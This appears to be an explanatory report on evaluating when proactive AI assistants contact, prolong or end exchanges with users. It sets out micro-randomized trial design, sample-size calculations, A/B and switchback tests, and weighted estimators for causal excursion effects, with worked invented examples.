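# Measuring whether the timing of AI assistant interactions helps or harms users

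## AI assistants that choose when to make contact

A proactive assistant is an AI system that can contact its user, or act on the user's behalf, without a request at that moment. Earlier chatbots replied only when a person typed something, so the person always decided when an exchange began. Since late 2025, several large companies have released assistants that can start some exchanges themselves.

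The same reminder may help at ten in the morning and be a nuisance at eleven at night. Measuring whether a message helps at a given moment requires comparing sending it with not sending it, for similar people at similar moments. Mobile health researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, because apps that encourage people to walk more or drink less also have to choose when to send messages. They developed two tools that are relevant to AI assistants. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) uses rules about a person's current state to decide when and how to offer support. A micro-randomized trial is an experiment that randomizes each participant again at every eligible decision point, often hundreds of times. Most of the trial evidence on timing comes from health apps, and it is still unclear how much of it applies to general-purpose assistants.

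### How current assistants start contact

An early example is Pulse, which OpenAI released as a preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." ChatGPT did research overnight, drawing on the user's past chats and feedback, and on email and calendar if the user had connected them. It delivered one set of visual cards each morning, and each card lapsed at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked about it. OpenAI was already exploring delivery at suitable moments through the day, such as a quick check before a meeting.

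Pulse lasted about nine months. In June 2026 OpenAI began retiring it in favor of scheduled tasks, which the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as a way to get reminders, hand over recurring work or have ChatGPT monitor something. In a monitoring task, the user picks a subject and ChatGPT searches the web and connected apps for changes. ChatGPT chooses when to notify the user, and does so only if it finds something worth reporting.

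OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks over many steps, and it keeps working between conversations toward a goal that the user has set. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that a dot can contact the user when it needs attention or more detail. A month later OpenAI began testing unprompted text messages from dots with Pro subscribers in the United States, with updates that it said "may be relevant for you". On 2 December 2026 the company extended dots worldwide to Plus, its $20-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of dots helping before the user asks. A dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because these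 events can happen at any time, a dot's messages about them do not follow a fixed schedule.

Meta released its own agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) mentions a feed of suggestions inside Muse as well as more explicit nudges, and names Duet as the answer to rival assistants from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also argues that unprompted contact makes commercial sense because many people open such a product with one idea, try it, and then don't know what to do next. A message from the assistant gets them started and keeps them going, he says, but too many messages will annoy people until they switch it off. Siegler thinks that Muse and dots both manage this balance well, though this is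 one enthusiast's impression after early testing. His argument also gives a reason to measure the effects of these messages, since a message that keeps a customer does not necessarily help the user.

### What users control, and what companies report

Scheduled tasks give users the most precise control over timing. According to OpenAI, users can choose an exact time or a broader window such as the morning, and can pause, resume, edit or delete a task from one page. No task can run more than once an hour, and ChatGPT may pause tasks that go unattended for a while. Pulse gave users more control over topics than over timing. A user who asked for a topic before 10 p.m. could usually expect it the next morning.

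OpenAI's controls for dots focus on permission. *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), a guide from the news site Thesis9, warns that separate scheduled tasks may keep running unless the user stops them too, so someone who pauses a dot to avoid interruptions may still be interrupted. OpenAI's launch-day safety article, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), covers secure sign-ins, rules that users write themselves and a separate check before a dot acts. These safeguards deal mainly with what a dot does to an account or a file, so a harmless text message sent at a bad moment could satisfy all of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* makes a general promise that each person "stays in control" but does not specify the hours of contact.

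As of early December 2026, no company named here appears to have published a comparison of people who received a message from an assistant with people who did not, whether for finished work, mood, sleep or any other outcome. Their published remarks so far are about use. When OpenAI retired Pulse, it wrote in a help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features are most useful when they are personalized, action-oriented and steerable by the user, and it pointed to "strong engagement" with tasks. College students who tried Pulse early had told the company that they began to find it useful once they said what they wanted to see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited first release of dots would help both the company and its users learn how people use them.

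### Starting, prolonging and ending

"Timing" covers three decisions, and they need separate measurements because the alternative to acting differs in each.

An assistant that starts contact distracts the user from what they are doing. But staying silent can also harm the user, for example when their flight has been moved to an earlier time and they don't know.

An assistant can prolong a conversation by following its answer with a question, an offer or a teaser for something more. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a similar feature in beta. According to OpenAI, after Codex replies, the text box may show a suggested next message, which the user can accept with one key. The user still has to press send, but the suggestion makes it easier to continue.

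The third decision is to end or pause. An assistant can close a conversation, suggest a break, or send nothing for an evening or a month. ChatGPT makes this kind of decision when it automatically pauses unattended tasks, though most users would probably never think of it as a decision. Pulse's last card of the day combined two of the three decisions. In it, ChatGPT told the user there was nothing more for today, listed what it had in mind for tomorrow, and asked what else they would like to see.

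A product can handle opening messages well and follow-up questions badly, or the reverse, and a single measure such as minutes of use won't distinguish between them. A well-timed opening message may reduce total use by saving its recipient half an hour of searching, while a follow-up question usually adds to it. Opening messages also reach anyone who has the product installed, but follow-up questions reach only people who have already chosen to talk, so a finding about the first group can't be assumed to hold for the second.

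### The just-in-time adaptive intervention framework

*Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (2018), by Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues, is the standard account of JITAIs. One of its examples is A-CHESS, an app for people recovering from alcohol dependence. The app sends an alert when the phone's location shows that its owner is approaching a place they have marked as risky, such as a favorite bar. The framework divides a design like this into six parts: decision points, intervention options, tailoring variables, decision rules, proximal outcomes and distal outcomes. It can be applied easily to an AI assistant, such as one that helps with a job search and can send a short check-in message asking how things are going and offering help with the next application.

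Decision points are the moments when the system must choose whether or how to act. Pulse had one a day. A scheduled task has at most one an hour, and an assistant that watches an inbox might have one for each new email. In a well-designed product, the assistant will send nothing at most decision points. Their spacing should match how quickly the person's situation changes. Location can change in minutes, so a daily decision point would not help someone walking toward a bar, but a job search changes little in five minutes.

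Intervention options are the things the system could do at a decision point. The job-search assistant could send the check-in as a text, put it on a card for the user to find later, or send nothing. Sending nothing has to be one of the options, because otherwise a designer can learn which message is best but not whether any message was better than none.

To choose among the options, the system needs information about the person, which the framework calls tailoring variables. Here they might include a free hour in the calendar, the days since the last application, and the time since the last message. Availability, which is separate, means that acting at that moment is safe and feasible. A user who is driving is unavailable, and no tailoring variable should override that.

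Decision rules specify which option to choose given the information. A simple rule for the check-in would be to send it if the user is available, the calendar shows a free hour and no message has gone out in the past three hours, and otherwise to stay silent. Designers of health apps have typically written such rules down in advance, including the thresholds. An assistant built on a language model may have no written rule. The model takes in the emails, the calendar and the chat history, and either produces a message or doesn't. This is still a decision rule in the framework's sense, since it turns a state into an action, but nobody can read it, and it may change whenever the company updates the model. Testing from the outside is therefore more important than it was for apps with written rules.

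The last two parts are the outcomes. A proximal outcome is the short-term result that an action is meant to change, measured minutes to a day later, such as whether the user spent at least ten minutes on the job search in the next hour. A distal outcome is the long-term result that ultimately matters, measured weeks or months later, such as a suitable job or the user's well-being in the spring. Designers work with proximal outcomes because they can measure them quickly and often, and expect them to add up to the distal outcome.

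A message can improve the proximal outcome, such as whether a student writes that evening, and still harm the user over a longer period. In an invented example, a student working on her thesis writes on 20 evenings out of 28 without an assistant. She then gets one that messages her on 14 of the 28 evenings. She writes on 13 of those 14, but on only 4 of the other 14, because she has come to wait for the prompt. The messages appear effective, since she writes on 93 percent of the evenings with a message and 29 percent of those without. But she now writes on 17 evenings instead of 20, which delays her thesis. Timing can also have a worse immediate effect and a better long-term one. An assistant that ends a conversation at one in the morning may irritate its user that night but leave them better rested a month later.

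### Why usage logs mislead

A company with millions of users has records of every message its assistant sent and much of what the users did next. A simple but potentially misleading way to measure the effects of timing is to compare the hour after each message with hours when the assistant sent nothing.

Comparing hours with and without messages can mislead because the system chose when to send them. If the job-search assistant checks in when the calendar shows a free afternoon, people are more likely to work on applications then anyway, and the effect of the free time will look like an effect of the message. If it instead writes to people who have fallen behind, the hours with messages will look worse than those without, and a helpful message can appear harmful. The error can therefore go in either direction, and collecting more records makes the estimate more precise without removing the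 error.

An analyst can try to correct for this by comparing similar moments, such as one free afternoon with another. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the system's choice and the user's behavior. They conceivably could if the system follows a rule with two thresholds, but that is much less likely if it uses a model that has read the user's inbox. For example, a recruiter's friendly reply may trigger a check-in, when the reply alone would have sent the user back to their applications. Monitoring tasks that notify people only when there is news always have this problem, because moments with news differ from moments without it.

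Response rates create two further problems. When a system pauses the tasks that people ignore, its remaining messages go increasingly to people who respond, so the response rate can climb month after month although no message has improved. A reply is also a poor outcome to measure, because nobody can reply to a message that the assistant did not send. The outcome has to be something that an observer could record equally well whether or not the assistant sends a message.

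Randomizing some of the decisions about when to make contact removes the problem. If a coin toss determines whether the check-in goes out, moments with and without a message are alike on average in everything that preceded the toss, including what nobody recorded.

### A running example: the check-in message

Suppose the job-search assistant runs for 28 days with five decision points a day, at 9:00, 11:30, 14:00, 16:30 and 19:00, for a total of 140 per user. The user is available at 80 percent of them, or 112. At the other 28, when the user is driving, for example, the assistant does not randomize and sends nothing. At each of the 112, it sends the check-in with probability 0.5, so the expected number of messages is 56 per user, or two a day. The available points without a message, also expected to number 56, are the comparison.

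With 112 tosses of a fair coin, users would receive 56 messages on average, and about 95 percent of users would receive between 46 and 66. The proximal outcome is whether the user spends at least ten minutes on the job search in the hour after the decision point. Decision points are two and a half hours apart, so each of these hours ends before the next toss. The distal outcome is the user's well-being three months after the start, self-reported in a questionnaire. Two messages a day for four weeks is enough for a habit to form and for irritation to build up.

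## How a micro-randomized trial works

The 28-day test of the check-in message is a micro-randomized trial (MRT). *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, proposed the design in 2015 for health apps that have to decide when to send messages. A conventional randomized trial gives an app to some people and not others, which shows whether the app helped on average but not which moments were good ones for a message. Comparing moments within the app group has the same problem as comparing moments in a usage log, because the app chose when to send each message. An MRT avoids this problem by randomizing whether to send a message at each moment. The paper illustrates the design with HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, and the check-in example uses the same five decision points a day.

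### From decision point to outcome

Researchers first choose the decision points. HeartSteps had five a day, at the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner, for a total of 210 per person over 42 days. Earlier data had shown that people regularly had a chance to walk at those times.

At each decision point, the software first checks whether the person is available. HeartSteps sent nothing to people who were driving, were already walking, or had snoozed the suggestions, which they could do for up to 12 hours. This check has to come before the random draw. If the software drew first and then canceled messages to drivers, the message group would lose its drivers while the no-message group kept them, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

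If the person is available, the software makes the draw with a probability the researchers set and acts on the result. HeartSteps sent a suggestion with probability 0.4, so someone who was always available would get two a day on average. Klasnja and colleagues chose a probability below 0.5 to limit the burden on participants. A wristband counted the person's steps for the next 60 minutes, whether or not a suggestion had been sent. At the next decision point, the software checks availability and draws again.

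One day of the check-in trial might leave this record for one user:

| Time | Available | Probability of sending | Result of draw | Ten minutes of job search in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | yes | 0.5 | send | yes |
| 11:30 | no (driving) | none | no draw | not compared |
| 14:00 | yes | 0.5 | stay silent | no |
| 16:30 | yes | 0.5 | stay silent | yes |
| 19:00 | yes | 0.5 | send | no |

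The 11:30 row stays in the record but is left out of the comparison, so the estimate describes available moments only. Which users are available can change as a trial goes on. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, expected some HeartSteps users to tire of the suggestions and keep turning them off, and others to take up walking and so already be walking at a decision point. By week six, the trial would be measuring the effect only on users who were still available. For this reason, Klasnja and colleagues suggest analyzing availability as an outcome too. If check-ins lead people to mute the assistant, the muting is a result of the trial as well as a source of missing data.

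### Why the trial must log the probability

With a fixed probability of 0.5, an analyst can compare average outcomes with and without a message, but that comparison can mislead when the probability varies. Suppose the assistant sends the check-in with probability 0.2 in the mornings and 0.8 in the evenings, and each user has as many morning points as evening ones. Suppose also that the message has no effect, so users put in their ten minutes of job searching after 40 percent of morning points and 20 percent of evening points whether or not they receive it. Because most messages go out in the evening and most silent points fall in the morning, the success rate is 24 percent after a message and 36 percent without one, and the message appears to lower the rate by 12 percentage points.

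The analyst corrects this by weighting each observation by one divided by the logged probability of what actually happened. A morning message then counts 5 times and an evening message 1.25 times, while a silent morning counts 1.25 times and a silent evening 5 times. This gives mornings and evenings equal weight in both groups, so both groups average 30 percent and the false effect disappears. The standard estimators for MRTs build on this kind of weighting. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) explains that the probability can depend on anything in the person's history up to that moment, as long as the researchers know what it was. Without a log, they would have to estimate it from the data, as anyone working from ordinary usage records must.

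Weighting can't help if the probability of a message is 0 or 1. If the assistant never writes at 9:00, there are no 9:00 messages to weight. A probability close to zero is nearly as bad, because at 0.01 each message counts a hundred times, and one user's unusual afternoon can noticeably change the result. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives the formal condition, called positivity, which requires the probability of each option to exceed some fixed number above zero at every available decision point.

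Within those limits, precision depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of sending. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.24 at the HeartSteps value of 0.4, so Klasnja and colleagues lost almost no precision by sending less often to reduce the burden on participants. When p is 0.1, it drops to 0.09, and the trial needs nearly three times as much data as at 0.5. Very low probabilities can still work when decision points are extremely frequent. Qian and colleagues describe a smoking-cessation study that randomizes every minute, with a tiny chance each time of sending a reminder to practice stress-reduction exercises.

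### Contact, timing and content

A micro-randomized trial can compare only the options it randomizes among. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol from October 2026, has the software send one of three kinds of reminder, chosen at random, at every mealtime. The researchers will learn which wording gets the most people to log a meal within two hours. Because the software always sends a reminder, they won't learn whether reminders help or whether mealtimes are a good time to send them.

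The check-in trial as described so far measures the effect of sending a check-in rather than staying silent at a typical available moment. Researchers can also estimate this effect separately for 9:00 and 19:00, which gives a rough idea of when check-ins help most. But the trial compares a check-in at 14:00 with silence at 14:00, not with a check-in at 15:00, so researchers can't use it to determine whether the assistant should have waited.

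To measure the effect of timing, the researchers randomly assign each check-in to be sent now or in an hour. For a decision point at 14:00, they measure the outcome from 14:00 to 16:00 in both cases. If they measured only the hour after each message, they would be comparing 14:00–15:00 with 15:00–16:00, and people may get more done after 15:00 regardless of the message. The shared window gives the delayed message a full hour to have an effect and closes before the next decision point at 16:30. If the user has become unavailable by 15:00, the assistant holds the message, but the analyst still counts the point as "in an hour", because dropping it would remove busy people from one group only.

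It's better to decide both whether and when to send a check-in with one random draw at each available point: silence with probability 0.5, a message now with 0.25 and a message in an hour with 0.25. Klasnja and colleagues recommend this kind of split when researchers want to know both whether something works and which version works best. Each user would have about 56 silent points, 28 immediate messages and 28 delayed ones. This keeps the total at 56 messages per user, whereas sending a check-in at every available point, now or later, would double it to 112.

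One trial randomized both contact and timing, though it used ordinary text messages. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analyzed 373 adults in StayWell, a 60-day program of texts about coping with stress. Each day the software picked one of six kinds of message or no message, with equal probability, and separately picked at random one of three three-hour windows between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Three hours later it asked people to rate their mood from 1 to 9. On average, none of the six kinds raised mood by more than 0.06 points compared with no message.

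The timing results are harder to interpret. Mood ratings were higher on days assigned the late-afternoon window, but this doesn't show that later messages work better, because a later message also meant a later rating and people may just feel better in the evening. Days without a message were also randomly assigned a window, so they show what mood would have been at the same hour without a message. Compared with those days, two of the six kinds of message worked less well in the late afternoon. The p-values were 0.03 and 0.04, which is weak evidence when a trial tests six kinds of message against several personal characteristics.

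### Why a few dozen people can be enough

Liao and colleagues' method calculates how many participants a trial needs to detect an average proximal effect. A researcher supplies the number of decision points, the randomization probability, the expected availability, the significance level and the desired power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect that exists. She also has to guess the size of the effect, in standard deviations of the outcome. Since the effect may grow while people learn to use the messages and fade once they get used to them, she specifies its size on the first day, its average over the trial and the day it peaks.

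To calculate sample sizes for HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues assumed no effect on the first day, a peak on day 29, a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If people are available half the time, detecting an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations requires 42 participants, and detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 155. If they are available 70 percent of the time, the required samples fall to 32 and 112. Both effects are below 0.20, which behavioral scientists usually call small, and Liao and colleagues conceded that their sample sizes "seem unbelievably small".

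The arithmetic is easier to follow if the effect stays the same throughout. Power then depends on this product:

N × T × a × p(1 − p) × d²

A trial has 80 percent power at the 5 percent level when N × T × a × p(1 − p) × d² reaches about 7.85, where N is the number of people, T the number of decision points per person, a the share of those points at which they are available, p the probability of sending a message and d the standardized effect. In the check-in trial, T is 140, a is 0.8 and p is 0.5, so detecting an effect of 0.10 requires 28 users, or about 30 after a correction for small samples. If users do ten minutes of job search in 30 percent of the hours when no message is sent, an effect of 0.10 would raise that share by 4.6 percentage points.

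By the same formula, a trial that makes one draw per person and watches for one hour needs about 3,140 people. The 28 users of the check-in trial, with 112 draws each, supply 3,136 draws. So an MRT needs about as many draws as the single-draw trial, but it collects them from far fewer people. It can do this because it compares each user with herself. Someone who searches for jobs all day does so whether or not she has just received a message.

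The calculation assumes that the effect is fairly similar for everyone. If users' individual effects were spread around the average of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the trial would need about 60 users instead of 28, and at least 31 however many draws each user had. Uneven noise can also reduce power. In one of Liao and colleagues' simulations with 42 participants, power was 0.69 instead of 0.80 when outcomes varied more after a suggestion than without one, and more at weekends. A trial will also be too small if its planners overestimate the effect or how often people are available.

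Measuring the effect of when a message is sent takes more users than measuring the effect of sending one at all. The combined check-in trial has only 28 immediate and 28 delayed messages per user, so detecting an effect of 0.10 takes 56 users. The difference between writing now and writing in an hour is also likely to be smaller than the difference between writing and not writing. If it is half as large, or 0.05, the trial needs about 224 users. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* covers only two options at a time. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a newer method for trials like this one, which randomize among several options and have a yes-or-no outcome.

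### A/B tests and switchback tests

Software companies normally run A/B tests, which assign each user once. For example, half the users might have check-ins switched on for 28 days and the other half have them off. The difference between the groups at the end includes the effects of prolonged use, such as habits and accumulated irritation, which an MRT can miss. The messages to the invented thesis student would have looked very effective in an MRT, but an A/B test on many students like her would have shown that they wrote less with the assistant than without it.

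An A/B test has the opposite weakness, since it can't show which of a user's 56 messages did any good. Some researchers therefore run both kinds of trial in one study. In the protocol *App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults*, some participants get repeatedly randomized messages and the others only answer surveys. By June 2025 the researchers had enrolled 58 of a planned 160 people. The sequential multiple assignment randomized trial falls between the two designs, since it re-randomizes people only occasionally. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing among trial designs, recommends it for studying the longer-term effects of weeks or months of treatment, and MRTs for studying effects in the next few hours.

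Switchback tests randomize blocks of time instead of people. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) defines them as experiments that assign the entire system to treatment or control over successive blocks of time. For example, a coin toss each day might decide whether all users of the job-search assistant get check-ins or none do. This design is useful when a message to one user can affect another, which both MRTs and A/B tests normally assume doesn't happen. If two people apply for the same job, a message that helps one may hurt the other. The assumption is harmless when the outcome is ten minutes of job searching, but not when it is who gets hired.

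The drawback is that this design provides few random draws. Twenty-eight one-day blocks provide only 28 draws, even if millions of people use the product. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) lists the resulting imprecision among the main challenges of the method. Shorter blocks would provide more draws, but messages sent in one block may then still affect people in the next, when no messages are sent. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this tradeoff as a central consideration in planning such tests.

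One remedy is to discard the data from the beginning of each block. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyzes systems in which old effects fade exponentially. In a standard switchback on such a system, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error requires a trial at least eight times as long. Discarding a "burn-in" period after each switch improved the results considerably in simulations.

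Earlier messages also affect later outcomes in an MRT. Randomization averages over them, so the estimate is the effect of one message on top of the trial's schedule of about two a day. The same message might have a different effect in a trial that sent four a day.

### When an algorithm sets the probabilities

In some trials the probabilities change as the data come in. In the follow-up to HeartSteps, algorithms personalize the probability of walking suggestions and of prompts to stop sitting, while motivational messages have a fixed probability, according to the trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. A common method is Thompson sampling, in which the algorithm estimates how likely it is that sending a message is better than not sending one for this user at this moment, then sends with that probability. For a user who ignores morning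 check-ins and acts on evening ones, the probabilities might become 0.03 at 9:00 and 0.97 at 19:00.

This gives the user better-timed messages during the trial but makes the effects harder to measure. Messages now cluster at certain hours, as in the example with mornings and evenings, so a plain comparison of averages is misleading again. The software has to log the exact probability at every draw, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the algorithm has updated. It also has to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do this with a clipping rate of 10 percent, which would turn 0.97 into 0.90. If one algorithm learns from all users, one user's response changes the probabilities for the next, which violates the assumption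 in Liao and colleagues' sample-size method that users are independent of each other.

Personalizing messages doesn't guarantee better results, either. The 373 people Figueroa and colleagues analyzed belonged to one of three groups in a larger study of 1,121 people. An algorithm personalized the type and timing of the second group's messages, and the third group got no coping messages. Depression symptoms fell by 25 percent over the 60 days, but the three groups did not differ significantly.

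Assistants built on language models pose a further problem, because nobody may know how likely the model was to write a message at a given moment. Researchers can solve this by adding separate software that, whenever the model proposes a check-in, sends it with probability 0.5 and otherwise holds it back. The trial then measures whether the model's messages help at the moments it picks. To find out whether check-ins would help more at other moments, researchers would also have to send some when the model proposed none.

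### Trials that involve language models

As of early December 2026, no published micro-randomized trial appears to have randomized when a general-purpose AI assistant contacts its users. The closest trials study specialized tools, and most of them randomize content.

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied 25 graduate psychotherapy students who practiced for five weeks with patients simulated by a language model. A decision point occurred each time a student started a practice session. After the session, the software chose one of four ways to review it, each with probability 0.25. These paired either AI feedback or no feedback with reflection on either the whole session or particular things the student had said. The trial randomized feedback and the type of reflection, but students decided when to practice,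 so the results can't show whether any moment was better than another.

Each student had between 1 and 14 random draws, with a median of 7. Students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks at 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.61 for the baseline, which was reflection on the whole session without feedback. The difference was 1.29 (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Neither of the other two combinations did significantly better than the baseline. The top-rated review did not clearly improve students' skills. They asked fewer good questions in the session after it, as measured by an automated classifier.

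The usefulness result is also based on limited data. Students rated only 91 of their 171 practices, and a software fault affected 48 percent of the decision points that should have led to reflection on the whole session, so some students never saw the questions. Louie and colleagues marked those points as unavailable. But the fault occurred after randomization and in only two of the four groups, so removing the points could have made the groups less comparable. When the researchers included them, the difference shrank to 1.00 but remained statistically significant. The trial does show that an MRT can run inside a language-model product where the user starts every session.

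*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes another trial that tested message content. Each day the software randomly chose one of five methods, some of which used a language model, to produce a motivational message. The message arrived at a time the participant had picked.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing the timing of an AI product. They are studying Wysa, a mental health chatbot that partly uses language models, in people aged 45 or older who have chronic pain along with depression or anxiety. Under one of their rules, if a user ignores the evening check-ins for a week but answers at least one in the morning, Wysa stops the evening check-ins and moves their content to the morning. In the planned MRTs, the software would make a random choice each time a user meets the conditions of a rule like this one. A conventional trial that comes before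 the MRTs enrolled its first participant in June 2025, and the researchers expected to finish recruiting in 2026. Their proximal outcome is engagement with the app, so at first they will learn which notifications get people to use Wysa. They plan to measure separately whether those people also feel better, using a questionnaire on depression and anxiety.

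## Estimating the immediate effect of a message

Before estimating an effect from a finished micro-randomized trial, researchers have to define which effect they mean, because a user's response at 14:00 on the tenth day may depend on every message she has received since the trial began. Statisticians developed the definitions and methods for health apps. The two trials that best illustrate them, HeartSteps and Drink Less, tested short prewritten notifications, so their results may not carry over to AI assistants.

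### Defining the effect

Suppose the assistant could send the job-search check-in to a user at 14:00, and the outcome is her minutes of focused work in the next half hour. She has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of minutes she would work if the assistant sent the message, and Y(0) is the number if it didn't. The effect of the message on her at that moment is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the assistant either sends the message or doesn't. Randomizing whether it sends the message lets researchers estimate the average difference over many moments.

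Repeated decisions make this harder, since her outcome at 14:00 may also depend on earlier messages. Each further yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible histories, and by the last of the 112 draws in the check-in trial there are about 5 × 10³³ potential outcomes. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, avoided this problem by changing only the current decision and leaving the earlier ones as the trial made them. Later papers call the result the causal excursion effect. It is the average effect on a proximal outcome of acting rather than not acting at one decision point, with earlier treatment as the trial assigned it. In symbols:

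β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

E means an average, and Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome measured after decision point t. Āₜ₋₁ stands for all earlier decisions, and the number after it is the current decision to send a message (1) or stay silent (0). The conditions after the vertical bar restrict the average to moments when the user is available (Iₜ = 1) and the chosen moderators have a particular value (Sₜ = s). A moderator is anything that may change the size of the effect, such as the day of the trial or whether the user is in the middle of a task. If researchers leave S empty, they get the average effect over all users available at that decision point.

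Researchers have to record moderators, such as whether the user is mid-task, before the draw. If the software checked only after the message arrived, the message might already have interrupted her, and the software would record her as between tasks.

An "excursion" is a brief departure from the trial's schedule. The effect depends on that schedule, so Boruvka and colleagues recommend always reporting the sending probabilities with the estimate.

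*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these trials, summarizes a whole trial in one number by averaging the effect across decision points, weighting each by the share of users available at it. This average can hide harm during part of the trial. In an invented example, a message adds 2 minutes of focused work in the first half of a trial, when 90 percent of users are available. In the second half, when many users have muted the assistant and only 30 percent are available, the message reduces focused work by 1 minute. The average effect is still +1.25 minutes, so researchers also need to report how the effect and availability changed over time.

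### A worked example

In another invented example, a message helps users slightly when they are between tasks and interrupts them when they are mid-task. The assistant is set up to send most of its messages between tasks.

| | Between tasks | Mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available decision points | 40% | 60% |
| Focused minutes in the next half hour, no message | 10 | 25 |
| Focused minutes in the next half hour, message | 11 | 22 |
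| Effect of the message | +1 | −3 |
| Probability of sending | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The true average effect of sending a message at an available moment, instead of staying silent, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1.4 minutes.

Out of 100 available decision points, 40 fall between tasks and 60 fall mid-task. The assistant sends 32 messages between tasks and 12 mid-task, and stays silent at 8 points between tasks and 48 mid-task. Users average (32 × 11 + 12 × 22) / 44 = 14.0 focused minutes after a message and (8 × 10 + 48 × 25) / 56 = 22.9 minutes without one. The raw difference is about −8.9 minutes, more than six times the true effect. Most of this gap arises because people who are mid-task do more focused work in the next half hour with or without a message, and the assistant sends them few messages.

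Weighting each observation by one divided by the probability of what happened removes this error. The 32 messages between tasks count 1.25 times each, for a total of 40, and the 12 mid-task messages count 5 times each, for a total of 60. The weighted totals for the silent points are also 40 and 60, so both groups have the same mix of moments as the whole trial. The weighted averages are 17.6 minutes with a message and 19.0 without, a difference of −1.4 minutes.

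An ordinary regression with context as a control variable would also give the right answer here, but only because 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from 0.5. A regression that estimates a single message effect gives more influence to contexts where the probability of sending a message is closer to 0.5. If the assistant sent mid-task messages with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, such a regression would give −1.8, while weighting would still give −1.4.

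Boruvka and colleagues showed the same error in simulated trials with 30 people and 30 decision points each. The true average effect was −0.20, and the probability of treatment depended on a moderator. An ordinary regression that controlled for the moderator estimated the effect as −0.17 when the moderator had a small influence on it, and −0.10 when the influence was large. In the second case, the regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 78 percent of the time. Their method gave −0.20 throughout, and its intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

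### Weighted and centered least squares

That method, weighted and centered least squares, uses the same weights as the example. It also includes a prediction of the outcome to reduce noise, and codes messages so that a bad prediction doesn't distort the result.

The analyst first drops the decision points at which the user was unavailable, then chooses a model for the effect, written Sβ. To estimate the overall average effect, she uses a model with a single number, β₀. To see whether the effect changes over time, she uses β₀ + β₁ × day.

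She then gives each remaining row the weight p̃/p, where p is the logged probability of what happened and p̃ is the probability of the same outcome in a reference trial she chooses. With a reference probability of 0.5, the weights in the example are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, the 32 messages and 8 silences between tasks count as 20 each, and the 12 messages and 48 silences mid-task count as 30 each. The weighted data resemble data from a trial that sent messages with probability 0.5 both between tasks and mid-task. The reference probability may vary only with the moderators in S. When Boruvka and colleagues let it depend on another variable in a simulation, the estimate moved from −0.20 to −0.14.

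Centering means subtracting the reference probability from the treatment indicator A, which is 1 for a message and 0 for silence. A message therefore counts as +0.5 and a silence as −0.5. The analyst also builds a working model, Zα, which predicts the outcome from what the trial recorded before the draw, such as how much the user was working in the previous half hour. Finally, she finds the values of α and β that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors:

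Σ (p̃/p) × [ Y − Zα − (A − p̃)Sβ ]²

The working model can be badly wrong without biasing β. Suppose it predicts 15 focused minutes mid-task when users average over 20. The error is the same for moments with and without a message, so it cancels out when the weighted +0.5s and −0.5s cancel within each context. This matters because by the end of a trial each user has a history of hundreds of draws and outcomes, which no analyst can expect to model correctly. A better working model only makes the estimate of β more precise, and the analyst does not interpret α.

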